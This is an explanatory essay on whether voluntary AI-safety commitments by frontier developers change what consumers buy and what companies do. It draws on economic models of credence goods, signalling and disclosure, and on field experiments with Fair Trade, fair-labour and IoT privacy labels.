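# Do voluntary public commitments on AI risk change what consumers buy and what companies do?

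## What AI companies have promised, and what would count as a change in behaviour

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it to. Companies in many industries make them, for instance on pollution or product safety. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, forbid some uses and, in extreme cases, hold back a system whose risks they cannot control. Breaking such a promise carries no penalty of its own, so a company needs some other reason to keep it. One possible reason is that customers may prefer to buy from a company that promises to be careful.

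### Four kinds of promise

In a joint pledge, several companies make the same commitments to a government. The two best known are the ones the White House secured in 2023 and the ones companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No company can rewrite a joint pledge alone, but each decides for itself how to interpret it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, and some do so often. *Published company policies*, an index kept by the research non-profit METR, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They run from version 1.0, published in September 2023, to version 3.4, which replaced a version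 from May 2026. Companies may revise their frameworks in good faith as knowledge of the risks changes, but anyone who asks whether Anthropic kept its promise has to choose which version to judge it against.

A use restriction is a company's rule that customers may not use its models for stated purposes, such as designing weapons. Keeping to the rule can mean turning down a sale, so its cost is easier to see than the cost of a promise to do more research.

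Labels and certificates let shoppers take in a company's promise quickly. The more demanding kind is third-party certification, in which an outside body checks that a company meets a standard. AI companies have also promised to label content, for example with watermarks that show a picture is machine-made, but these labels don't show how carefully a company tests its models.

### What the companies signed

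Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, 2024, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*).

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. The companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. They will "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments, and "invest in cybersecurity" to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy of the model. They will reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop ways for users to recognise machine-made sound and images. They will "publicly report" what their models can do, where they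 fail, and which uses are appropriate. They will also prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and build systems that help with "society's greatest challenges", including climate change and cancer detection.

Much of the wording in the White House commitments describes effort rather than a result. Read literally, a promise to invest in cybersecurity is met by spending any amount on it. Other passages are firmer. An auditor could check, for example, whether only staff whose jobs require it have access to the model weights. To score companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the text didn't specify what would count as fulfilling them. They also noted that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the signatories.

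The commitments cover less than the headlines suggested. The July 2023 promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company behind its rivals could launch a new model that those promises didn't cover. The September version closed that gap by comparing each model with the same company's previous best. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

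The Seoul commitments go further on the most serious dangers. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). MLex (2025) reported four more signatories the following February: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company commits to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

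That is the strongest sentence in either document, but it leaves much to the company's judgement. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and does its own assessment of whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

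On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a third joint pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed on four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no means of enforcing it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Outside audits bring the accord closer to certification than the earlier pledges were, but the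 auditors will report to the board, and customers will learn the results only if somebody publishes them.

### The consumer argument and its rivals

The 2026 signatories gave a commercial reason for their pledge. In the passages that appear in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they declare every company responsible for developing its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it more briefly at the White House. "Safety is how trust is earned", Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quoted him as saying. For trust of this kind to make companies behave differently, five things have to be true:

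1. Buyers learn of the commitment.
2. They believe it.
3. They value it enough to choose a different product or pay a different price.
4. The gain to the company exceeds the cost of keeping the promise.
5. The company therefore changes its conduct, and not only its statements.

The argument needs all five premises, so it can be weak even when each one looks plausible. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The 70% figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows why evidence for one premise, such as a survey in which people say they care about safety, does little to establish the conclusion.

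In August 2026, a White House meeting with the leading developers produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government was not publishing the rules. The framework may affect safety, but consumers cannot reward a company for following rules they cannot read.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI company has ten million subscribers and earns five dollars a month from each after expenses. Keeping a promise would cost it 30 million dollars a year. Each subscriber is worth 60 dollars a year, so the promise would have to win or retain 500,000 subscribers, 5% of the current total, to cover that cost. Those subscribers must also be willing to leave if the company breaks the promise. Otherwise the company could earn just as much by announcing the promise and save the 30 million by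 not keeping it.

This is why the last premise separates conduct from statements. Conduct includes running a dangerous-capability test, restricting access to weights or delaying a launch, while a blog post about the importance of testing is a statement. The distinction is less clear when a company has promised to publish something, as with the Seoul frameworks, because publishing is then part of keeping the promise. Even so, a framework that never alters a decision about a model has changed only what the public can read.

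Commitments could also change what companies do without any help from consumers. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued for the White House commitments on grounds that barely involve consumers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, and the testing and reporting that companies promised would give it evidence. Auditors and researchers would gain access to systems they could not otherwise examine, and competitors would tell each other about shared dangers. Nonnecke added that US courts might strike down a law requiring the same disclosures, which would make voluntary commitments more dependable. Employees, investors and business customers could also apply pressure. If this account is right, companies may change their conduct even if their consumer sales stay the same.

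A less flattering account is that companies make voluntary commitments mainly to hold off regulation. Supporters of the 2023 pledge expected it to lead to regulation instead. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a "bridge to government action", and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hoped in its statement *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that binding rules would follow. The 2026 accord fits the less flattering account better. Duball called it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, although Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that its text acknowledges that turning the steps into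 law "may make sense" over time. On this account, the effect to look for is legislatures passing stricter rules later, or in weaker form, than they otherwise would have.

The accounts are compatible. The same pledge could give a regulator useful evidence, please a few customers and make a bill seem less urgent.

### Keeping a promise and changing because of it

Compliance is the degree to which a company does what it promised. Wang and colleagues measured compliance with the White House commitments and found that the average signatory could document about half of what it had promised. Additionality is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. Promises change companies only if there is additionality, and compliance is a poor guide to it.

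All sixteen signatories kept the White House promise to report what their models can do, but the promise may not have changed their behaviour. As Wang and colleagues remarked, market forces clearly encourage such reporting, because a developer with an impressive new model wants people to know about it. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework raises a similar difficulty, since some companies already had one. The UK government's announcement applied the promise to companies "where they have not done so already". Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit, and OpenAI had adopted one in 2023. Seoul cannot have caused these first frameworks, though it may have influenced later versions.

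A company can also break many of its promises and still change its behaviour because of them. For example, it might promise ten practices, two of which it would have adopted anyway, and end up adopting five. It has then broken half its promises, but the commitment has led it to adopt three practices it otherwise would not have.

Selection bias makes it hard to tell what a pledge added by comparing companies that signed with companies that did not. Companies that join a programme already differ from those that stay out, and a careful company can easily promise to be careful. Something similar shows up even among the signatories to the White House commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues scored them, so the researchers suspected that the promises had been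 a better fit for the early signers' existing business practices.

Researchers often deal with selection with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure participants and non-participants before and after the programme begins, then compare how much each group changed rather than the groups' levels. In the following invented example, a pledge covers ten safety practices, and the figures are the average number that companies in each group follow.

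| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Non-signatories | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Signatories now follow six of the ten practices they promised, so compliance is 60%. They followed five before the pledge, while companies that didn't sign went from three to four over the same period. The estimated effect of the pledge is therefore (6 − 5) − (4 − 3) = 0. Signatories were already two practices ahead before anyone signed, so comparing only the final figures would wrongly attribute that gap to the pledge. Tracking only the signatories would wrongly attribute their one-practice improvement to it, since the other companies improved by the same amount.

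The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the pledge, signatories would have changed by as much as non-signatories did. Economists call this parallel trends, and it allows the two groups to start from different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same pace in the years before the pledge. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that they would have kept doing so without the pledge.

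The assumption can fail in several ways. Signatories may already have adopted all the easy practices and would have stayed at five without the pledge. In that case the pledge added one practice, and the estimate of zero is too low. Laws can make the estimate too high. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, records that five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. If such rules apply mostly to companies that have also signed pledges, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the law for the effect of the pledge.

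The comparison is also misleading if non-signatories copy the signatories. In the invented case, non-signatories may have adopted their fourth practice because the pledge had made it normal in the industry. The pledge would then have improved both groups, and subtracting one change from the other would hide its effect.

A more basic problem for AI is the shortage of companies to compare signatories with. Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had already made the White House commitments, and the Seoul text repeats most of those promises, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two pledges. xAI and the French developer Mistral did not make the White House commitments and could have served as a comparison group, but both signed in Seoul, ten months after the first White House signatories.

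## When a promise tells a buyer anything

So few AI companies are outside the pledges that comparing them with signatories can show little about the pledges' effects. Theory can still narrow the question. The consumer argument holds only if buyers believe a promise and the gain from making it exceeds the cost of keeping it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, economists worked out when each condition should hold, using examples such as used cars, job applicants and boxes of apples.

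### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search attribute by inspecting the product before they pay, and an experience attribute by using it. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence" for qualities that buyers cannot check even after using the product. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part.

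An AI chatbot has attributes of all three kinds. A buyer can look up the subscription price and can judge after a few weeks whether the answers are helpful. But no amount of use will show whether the developer tested the model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a thief could copy the weights.

A customer also learns little from the absence of a disaster, because careful and careless developers both go nearly every year without causing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careful developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a customer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, a year without a catastrophe should raise the customer's estimate of the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 50.02%.

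*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how bad goods can drive good ones out of a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer, while the other half are bad ("lemons") and worth 4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about 7,000. Owners who value their good cars at 8,000 keep them, so only lemons remain on sale and the price falls to 4,000. No good cars are sold, even though a sale at 9,000 would have benefited both buyer and owner.

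An AI developer that spends heavily on preventing catastrophes is like the owner of the good car. If customers cannot tell it from a careless rival, it cannot charge more, so it must either absorb the extra cost or cut back. It does not have to leave the market, because customers also care about qualities they can observe. But it has no sales incentive to keep spending on prevention.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small experimental market of this kind. They gave 330 participants 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, but one lemon in three also scored high. With six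 lemons among the ten systems, a participant had a 40% chance of picking a good one at random and a 67% chance when choosing among the high scorers.

With the scores, participants avoided lemons at high rates, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. They chose better systems but handed over no more decisions than before. The scores helped less when nine of the ten systems were lemons. Even participants with complete information, who could identify the good systems with certainty, gave those systems only about 58% of the decisions.

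So people can act on partial information about an AI product. But participants in the experiment had an easier task than a real buyer weighing a promise about catastrophic risk. The scores were genuine, participants learned after every round whether the answer had been right, and a good choice earned them money.

### Who gains when a company is careful

Catastrophic AI risk is largely an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. If somebody uses a stolen model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be customers of the company that built it.

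Suppose a safety measure costs a company $300 million a year and prevents $8 billion in expected harm, spread evenly over the world's roughly eight billion people. Each person gains about one dollar, so the company's ten million subscribers gain about $10 million in total. Even if they understood the measure perfectly and paid all that it was worth to them, they would cover only about a thirtieth of its cost. A self-interested subscriber wouldn't pay even the one dollar, because they would get the protection whether or not they paid.

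Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argue in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that AI developers stand to capture a large share of the profits from their models while other people bear the harms. The harms they discuss, lost work and the decay of freely available information online, are far less severe than a catastrophe, but the customer's incentive is the same. Someone who generates a picture instead of hiring an artist saves money, and the artist loses the commission.

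Privacy is also largely a credence attribute, because users can rarely check what a company does with their conversations. But users themselves suffer if the company leaks those conversations, so they have a selfish reason to pay for privacy that they mostly lack for protection against epidemics. If shoppers pay more for smart devices with good privacy labels, this is decent evidence about promises to protect data but much weaker evidence about promises to test for dangerous abilities.

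Plenty of people pay extra for things that help strangers. Customers might also take a company's care about weapons as a hint that it is careful about things that affect them directly, such as their data or their children's safety. That would be reasonable if the same companies tend to be careful about both.

### Promises that a careless company cannot afford

Even a customer who cares deeply about strangers needs a reason to believe the promise. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that something a job applicant chooses to do can reveal their ability to an employer only if it is easier for capable applicants than for others. An action that conveys information for this reason is called a signal.

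In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 unit of output and more able workers produce 2. Education doesn't change what either group produces. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, and a more able worker half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so getting *y*\* units raises a worker's wage by 1.

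Less able workers will skip the education if it costs them more than the reward of 1, which means *y*\* > 1. More able workers will get it if *y*\*/2 < 1, which means *y*\* < 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. With the bar at 1.5, education costs a more able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5, so only the more able worker gains from it. The employer is then right to treat education as a mark of ability, even though nobody learns anything useful.

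The same condition for an AI company's promise is:

*careful company's cost of keeping it < reward for making it < careless company's cost of keeping it*

Some promises plausibly help buyers identify companies that take more care over safety, because those promises are harder for less careful companies to keep. For example, a company that has tested a model throughout its development can promise to hold the release until the model passes outside tests, and expect a short delay. A company that left its safeguards until the end would face a long one. A promise to publish an essay about safety is about equally easy for both companies to keep, so it doesn't help customers tell them apart.

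Suppose a company has ten million subscribers who each pay 240 dollars a year, or 2.4 billion dollars in total. If promising to wait for the tests raises subscriptions by 2%, the promise is worth 48 million dollars a year. (This counts all the new revenue as profit, which overstates the gain.) If waiting costs a careful company 30 million, it gains 18 million overall. If the delay costs a careless company 300 million, it would need 12.5% more subscribers, or 1.25 million, to break even within the year. Because the reward lies between the two costs, customers who see a company keep this promise can conclude that it is careful.

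Whether the promise separates the two companies depends on how long the new subscribers stay. If they stayed for seven years, they would bring in 336 million dollars, and the careless company could afford the delay too. Customers could then no longer use the promise to tell the companies apart, but both companies would wait for the tests. That is better for everyone else than a promise only the careful company keeps, because such a promise leaves the careless company as careless as before, at least until it loses enough customers to reconsider.

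A careful company may also prefer not to signal at all. Suppose 80% of the workers in Spence's example are more able. If nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.8. If the employer instead requires an education level of 1.5 for the higher wage, a more able worker earns 2 but spends 0.75 on education, which leaves 1.25. AI companies that the public already trusts could likewise lose by having to prove that they deserve that trust.

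### When an empty promise pays

Spence's applicants cannot pretend to have the education. An AI company can make a promise, collect the reward and then not do what it promised. This pays when:

*reward > probability of detection × penalty*

Suppose the company in the example would lose 200 million dollars in business if customers found out its promise was empty. An empty promise worth 48 million is then profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below 48/200, or 24%. This assumes the company keeps the 48 million after being caught. If it loses that as well, the threshold falls to about 19%. The table assumes the company keeps the money and shows the careless company's choices in millions of dollars.

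| Choice | Reward | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise and keep it | 48 | 300 | −252 |
| Promise and break it, 10% chance of detection | 48 | 20 | +28 |
| Promise and break it, 50% chance of detection | 48 | 100 | −52 |

Once the chance of detection passes 24%, the careless company does best by promising nothing. This helps customers, who can then trust the promises they do hear, but the company still releases its model without waiting.

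If the company has already promised, the outcome is worse for safety. It keeps the reward whatever it does next, so it compares a delay costing 300 million with a penalty of at most 200 million. It would release the model even if it were certain that customers would find out. The careful company, whose delay costs only 30 million, does better by keeping its word as long as the chance of detection is above 15%. Reputation can therefore enforce promises that are cheap to keep much more easily than expensive ones, and the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot reduce could be very expensive.

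The size of the penalty for breaking a promise depends mostly on future profits. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, builds on a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to charge more than their costs for years to come and don't want to lose that income. Spence left reputation out of his job-market model because applicants look for work too rarely to build one. AI companies sell to the same people every month, so they have a reputation to protect, though a company that doubts it will survive the next two years has less to lose.

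A customer who knows that some AI developers are sincere still has to work out which ones. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, model a market in which some people mean what they say because they dislike lying. They find that this honesty makes trade more likely only if claims are also traceable.

### What buyers make of silence

A more hopeful argument, which economists call unravelling, is that customers can learn about careless companies from what those companies leave out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller whose box could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it but may not lie. If the box is labelled "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would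 have put seven on the label and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Once buyers think this way, every seller with at least one apple gains by disclosing the number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot falsify it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman hides only very unfavourable facts, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. Suppose AI customers reasoned like this. A developer that published no results from its tests of whether its model could help make biological weapons would look as bad to them as one with terrible results, so developers would disclose their results without a law requiring it.

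The argument depends on conditions that are hard to meet in AI. Buyers must be able to verify claims easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no clear meaning. "We take safety seriously" can't be checked for the same reason. Milgrom's version also requires buyers to notice when a seller is withholding something, but most AI customers don't know which tests a developer could have run.

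Companies can also have innocent reasons for staying silent. The Seoul commitments let them withhold some commercially sensitive details, and publishing the full results of testing a model for weapons risks might help someone build a weapon. Customers then can't tell whether a company is protecting secrets or hiding a failure. And unlike the apple seller, who knows what is in the box, a developer may never have run the test. If customers don't hold that against the developer, it has a reason not to run the test.

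Grossman describes another option for sellers when buyers cannot verify quality. A car maker can't easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which would be expensive for makers of bad cars. AI companies could offer similar guarantees for ordinary faults. A guarantee against catastrophe would mean little, because the losses could exceed everything the company owns.

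Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple laboratory game that removed most of these complications. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average they predicted this correctly. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

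A hypothetical example shows how this insufficient scepticism helps low-quality sellers. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and buyers assume a silent seller is a 2.5. Sellers at 3, 4 and 5 disclose their quality. Sellers at 1 and 2 gain by staying silent, so buyers who pay for 2.5 receive 1.5 on average. Fully sceptical buyers would assume a silent seller is a 1, so even sellers at 2 would disclose.

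Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback, which makes the result more worrying for catastrophic risk than for most products. People who buy a disappointing wine with a vague label can learn to distrust vague labels, but customers of an AI company that hides poor test results may never get that feedback, or may get it only from a disaster.

### When one company's failure costs its rivals

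Customers who know little about individual developers may judge them all together instead of giving each company its own reputation. Tirole (1993) models this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. In his model, people see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they also rely on how the group has behaved. They would ignore the group's reputation if they could see everything a member had done, and no member would have a reason to protect that reputation if they could see nothing.

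Tirole's main application is corruption, and the model shows how a temporary lapse can do permanent damage. Members who cheated once have tarnished their records, so they have less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers have clean records, but people suspect them anyway because so many earlier members cheated. If the suspicion lasts long enough, honesty earns the newcomers too little to be worthwhile, so they cheat as well, and people then suspect the next arrivals too.

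The groups in this model consist of people, such as officials or a car maker's workers. The model extends to rival AI companies only if customers have trouble telling the companies apart. Customers can easily compare speed or writing style, but they have almost no information about how secure each company's model weights are. After a serious failure at one developer, some customers might well conclude that AI companies in general don't keep their safety promises.

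This weakens the penalty for an empty promise. If the 200 million dollars of lost business in the earlier example falls equally on four companies, the offender loses only 50 million. An empty promise worth 48 million to it is then profitable unless the chance of detection is above 96%. The other three companies lose 150 million between them for something they didn't do. They also have less reason to spend money on keeping their own promises, because a rival's failure could destroy the trust they gain by doing so.

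If customers can't tell AI companies apart, one company's failure can hurt them all. The companies then have a strong reason to watch one another, and a joint pledge with real checks could be worth more to them than separate promises. Without checks, a joint pledge lets the least careful member benefit from the others' reputation. If customers can tell the companies apart, those of a company that fails may leave for its rivals, who then profit from having been careful.

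### Wording, cost and checking

Others are more likely to catch a company breaking a promise if the promise is specific. Hardly any conduct would breach the White House promise to "invest in cybersecurity", and an outsider who suspected a breach of the Seoul rule against deploying dangerous models would first have to win an argument about the company's own threshold. If a company instead promised that no more than 50 employees would have access to its model weights, one leaked list of who had access could show that it had broken its promise.

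Customers also have to see what a company gives up to keep a promise. A company that quietly holds a model back for two months bears the full loss from the delay, but its customers may assume that the engineers ran into trouble. Customers can more easily notice a company turning away a powerful buyer, so Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon may be a costly signal. Visible losses can also mislead customers. A company whose model isn't ready can describe an unavoidable delay as a sacrifice for safety, and a careless company can do this as easily as a careful one.

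Outside checking is the most direct remedy for a credence attribute, because an expert can inspect what customers never see. It affects customers only if they hear the result, which the September 2026 accord doesn't guarantee. Suppose its auditors catch half of all broken promises and the public learns of 40% of those. The chance of exposure is then 20%, below the 24% threshold, so the careless company in the example still gains 8 million dollars by making a promise it doesn't intend to keep. If the auditors published everything they found, the chance would be 50%, and the company would lose 52 million dollars by making the same promise.

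## How labels changed purchases and products in other industries

The third premise of the consumer argument is that customers who believe a company's promise will buy differently because of it. An outside check can give them a reason to believe the promise, but the company gains nothing from their belief unless it changes what they buy. This premise is hard to test on AI because developers don't sell the same model with and without a safety commitment. Shops can test it with coffee or clothes by labelling a product in some branches but not others and comparing sales.

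### Coffee, candles and suits

Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in poor countries a minimum price for their crop and bans forced and child labour. Buyers cannot tell from the product how much the farmer earned, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. In both respects the label resembles a promise about catastrophic AI risk.

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), tested a Fair Trade label in 26 New England stores of a large grocery chain. For four weeks, half the stores put the label on bulk bins of the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees. The other half used a placebo label of the same size and colour that gave only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. The placebo controlled for the attention any new sign can attract, and the swap let the researchers compare each store with itself.

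Sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label, a gain of roughly 30 dollars a week per store on normal sales of about 300 dollars. Some of that gain came from shoppers switching from the most similar unlabelled coffee, whose sales fell by about 9%. Total loose coffee sales rose by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance.

A second experiment tested whether shoppers would pay more. Some stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and displayed a label linking the higher price to Fair Trade. The others displayed a Fair Trade label but kept the usual price.

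| Coffee | Price per pound | Change in price | Change in quantity sold | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 to $12.99 | +8.3% | +2.4% | +0.3 |
| Coffee Blend | $10.99 to $11.99 | +9.1% | −30.2% | −3.3 |

Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity sold divided by the percentage change in price. For the blend, it is −30.2 / 9.1 = −3.3, so each 1% increase in price reduced the quantity sold by about 3.3%.

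To see what the label contributed, Hainmueller and colleagues looked at how sales of the same coffees had responded to earlier price changes with no message about Fair Trade. The price elasticities clustered around −4. At that rate, the French Roast would have lost about a third of its sales, but with the label it lost none. The blend would have lost about 36% and lost 30% with the label, so the label barely helped. Many of the blend's buyers seem to have wanted a cheap coffee, and one other coffee still cost $10.99.

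The French Roast result is less certain than it looks. Its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.55 to 2.12, so the price rise could have cut sales by as much as 13%, though that is still much less than a third. The comparison also relies on past promotions, which were price cuts, and shoppers may respond differently to a rise.

Charging more for both coffees would have left the stores' revenue almost unchanged. At average weekly sales, each store would have earned about 22 dollars more a week from the French Roast and about 24 dollars less from the blend. A seller can profit from customers who care about a label only if it can charge them more without driving away the rest.

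Other experiments tested labels about factory working conditions. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, ran one in 2005 at ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive furnishings store in Manhattan. The store put a "Fair and Square" sign beside one brand of candles and one brand of towels, and left a rival brand of each without a sign. Sales of the labelled brands rose by around 10%, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The store then raised the labelled brands' prices by 10%, and sales were 16% above normal for candles and 34% above normal for towels. After a later price rise of 20%, sales were 26% above normal for candles and 32% above normal for towels.

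Oddly, sales rose with the price, perhaps because customers found the label more believable on a more expensive product or took the price as a sign of quality. The researchers could not tell which, because the store didn't let them raise the price of unlabelled goods. Part of the increase also came from the higher price itself. The researchers measured sales in dollars, and 26% more revenue at prices 20% higher means only about 5% more candles sold.

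The experiment took place in a single store known for supporting social causes, and the researchers did not choose at random which brands to label. Sales of the rival towels fell by about 25% when the labelled towels carried a higher price, even though the rival's maker had assured the store that it met the same labour standards. Customers were rewarding the sign rather than the standards, which complicates the consumer argument.

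*The Socially Conscious Consumer?* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) reports a later trial that was much larger and properly randomised, covering 111 Banana Republic outlet stores in 38 US states. Over four weeks in 2010, some stores displayed a sign about fair and safe working conditions, some displayed a sign about fashion, and some had no sign. The fair-labour sign raised sales of a 130-dollar women's suit by about 14%, with a 90% confidence interval from 2% to 26%. It had no detectable effect on sales of 18-dollar yoga trousers or 12-dollar T-shirts.

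The suit result is less certain than the headline figure makes it seem. Its p-value was 0.06, so a sign with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. Across three products, such a sign would produce at least one result like this about 17% of the time, if the tests are independent. But the setting was hard for any ethical label, because outlet shoppers are looking for bargains and no outsider had verified the company's claim on the sign.

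The coffee experiment is the best of the three, and it supports a modest version of the third premise. Some shoppers will choose a product that helps strangers at no extra cost, and a smaller group will pay about 8% more. Whether this changes what a company does depends on how much the change would cost the company. Fair Trade certification adds so little to the price of a cup that many retailers absorb it, whereas holding back an AI model can cost a developer a large part of its income.

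### Labels that protect the buyer

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues studied labels for smart speakers and smoke detectors, which are part of the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday devices that connect to the internet. Poor security in these products puts the buyer's own home at risk. The researchers designed the study to estimate willingness to pay, the most a buyer would spend on a feature, and to give participants a reason to answer honestly.

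Each participant saw a list of choices between two discount coupons for a new 60-dollar device. One coupon was always worth 35 dollars but applied to a version with, for example, no security updates. The other applied to a version with automatic updates, and its value fell from 35 dollars to 10 in steps of five. Someone who chose the safer version with a 20-dollar coupon but not with a 15-dollar one valued the updates at between 15 and 20 dollars. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and carry out the participant's choice, so a false answer could leave the participant with a worse deal. The device did not exist, and the researchers explained this afterwards and paid everyone a 10-dollar bonus.

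Of the study's 180 participants, 130 judged features one at a time. They valued automatic updates at about 12 dollars compared with none, and storing their data without their identity attached, rather than with it, at about 13 dollars. They recognised that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, was safer than a password alone, but they would not pay more for it, mainly because it was a nuisance. AI companies could face the same problem with safeguards that make a chatbot slower or lead it to refuse more requests.

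The remaining 50 participants compared complete labels for a smart speaker. They would pay about 34 dollars more, over half the speaker's price, for one with the most protective label than for one with no disclosures. They would pay about 23 dollars more for the speaker with no disclosures than for one whose label showed weak practices. Fifteen of the 50 explained that they assumed an unlabelled device was much like others on the market.

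A manufacturer with poor security therefore does better to leave the label off, and customers do not distrust unlabelled products enough to force it to disclose. Emami-Naeini and colleagues concluded that governments should require such labels.

The sums are probably higher than the same people would pay in a shop. Participants spent about 15 minutes thinking about security, and the researchers checked that the 50 who compared complete labels understood every item on them. In the first phase, people who could define the features correctly were willing to pay about four dollars more. Real shoppers don't get this preparation, and they also compare sound quality and brand.

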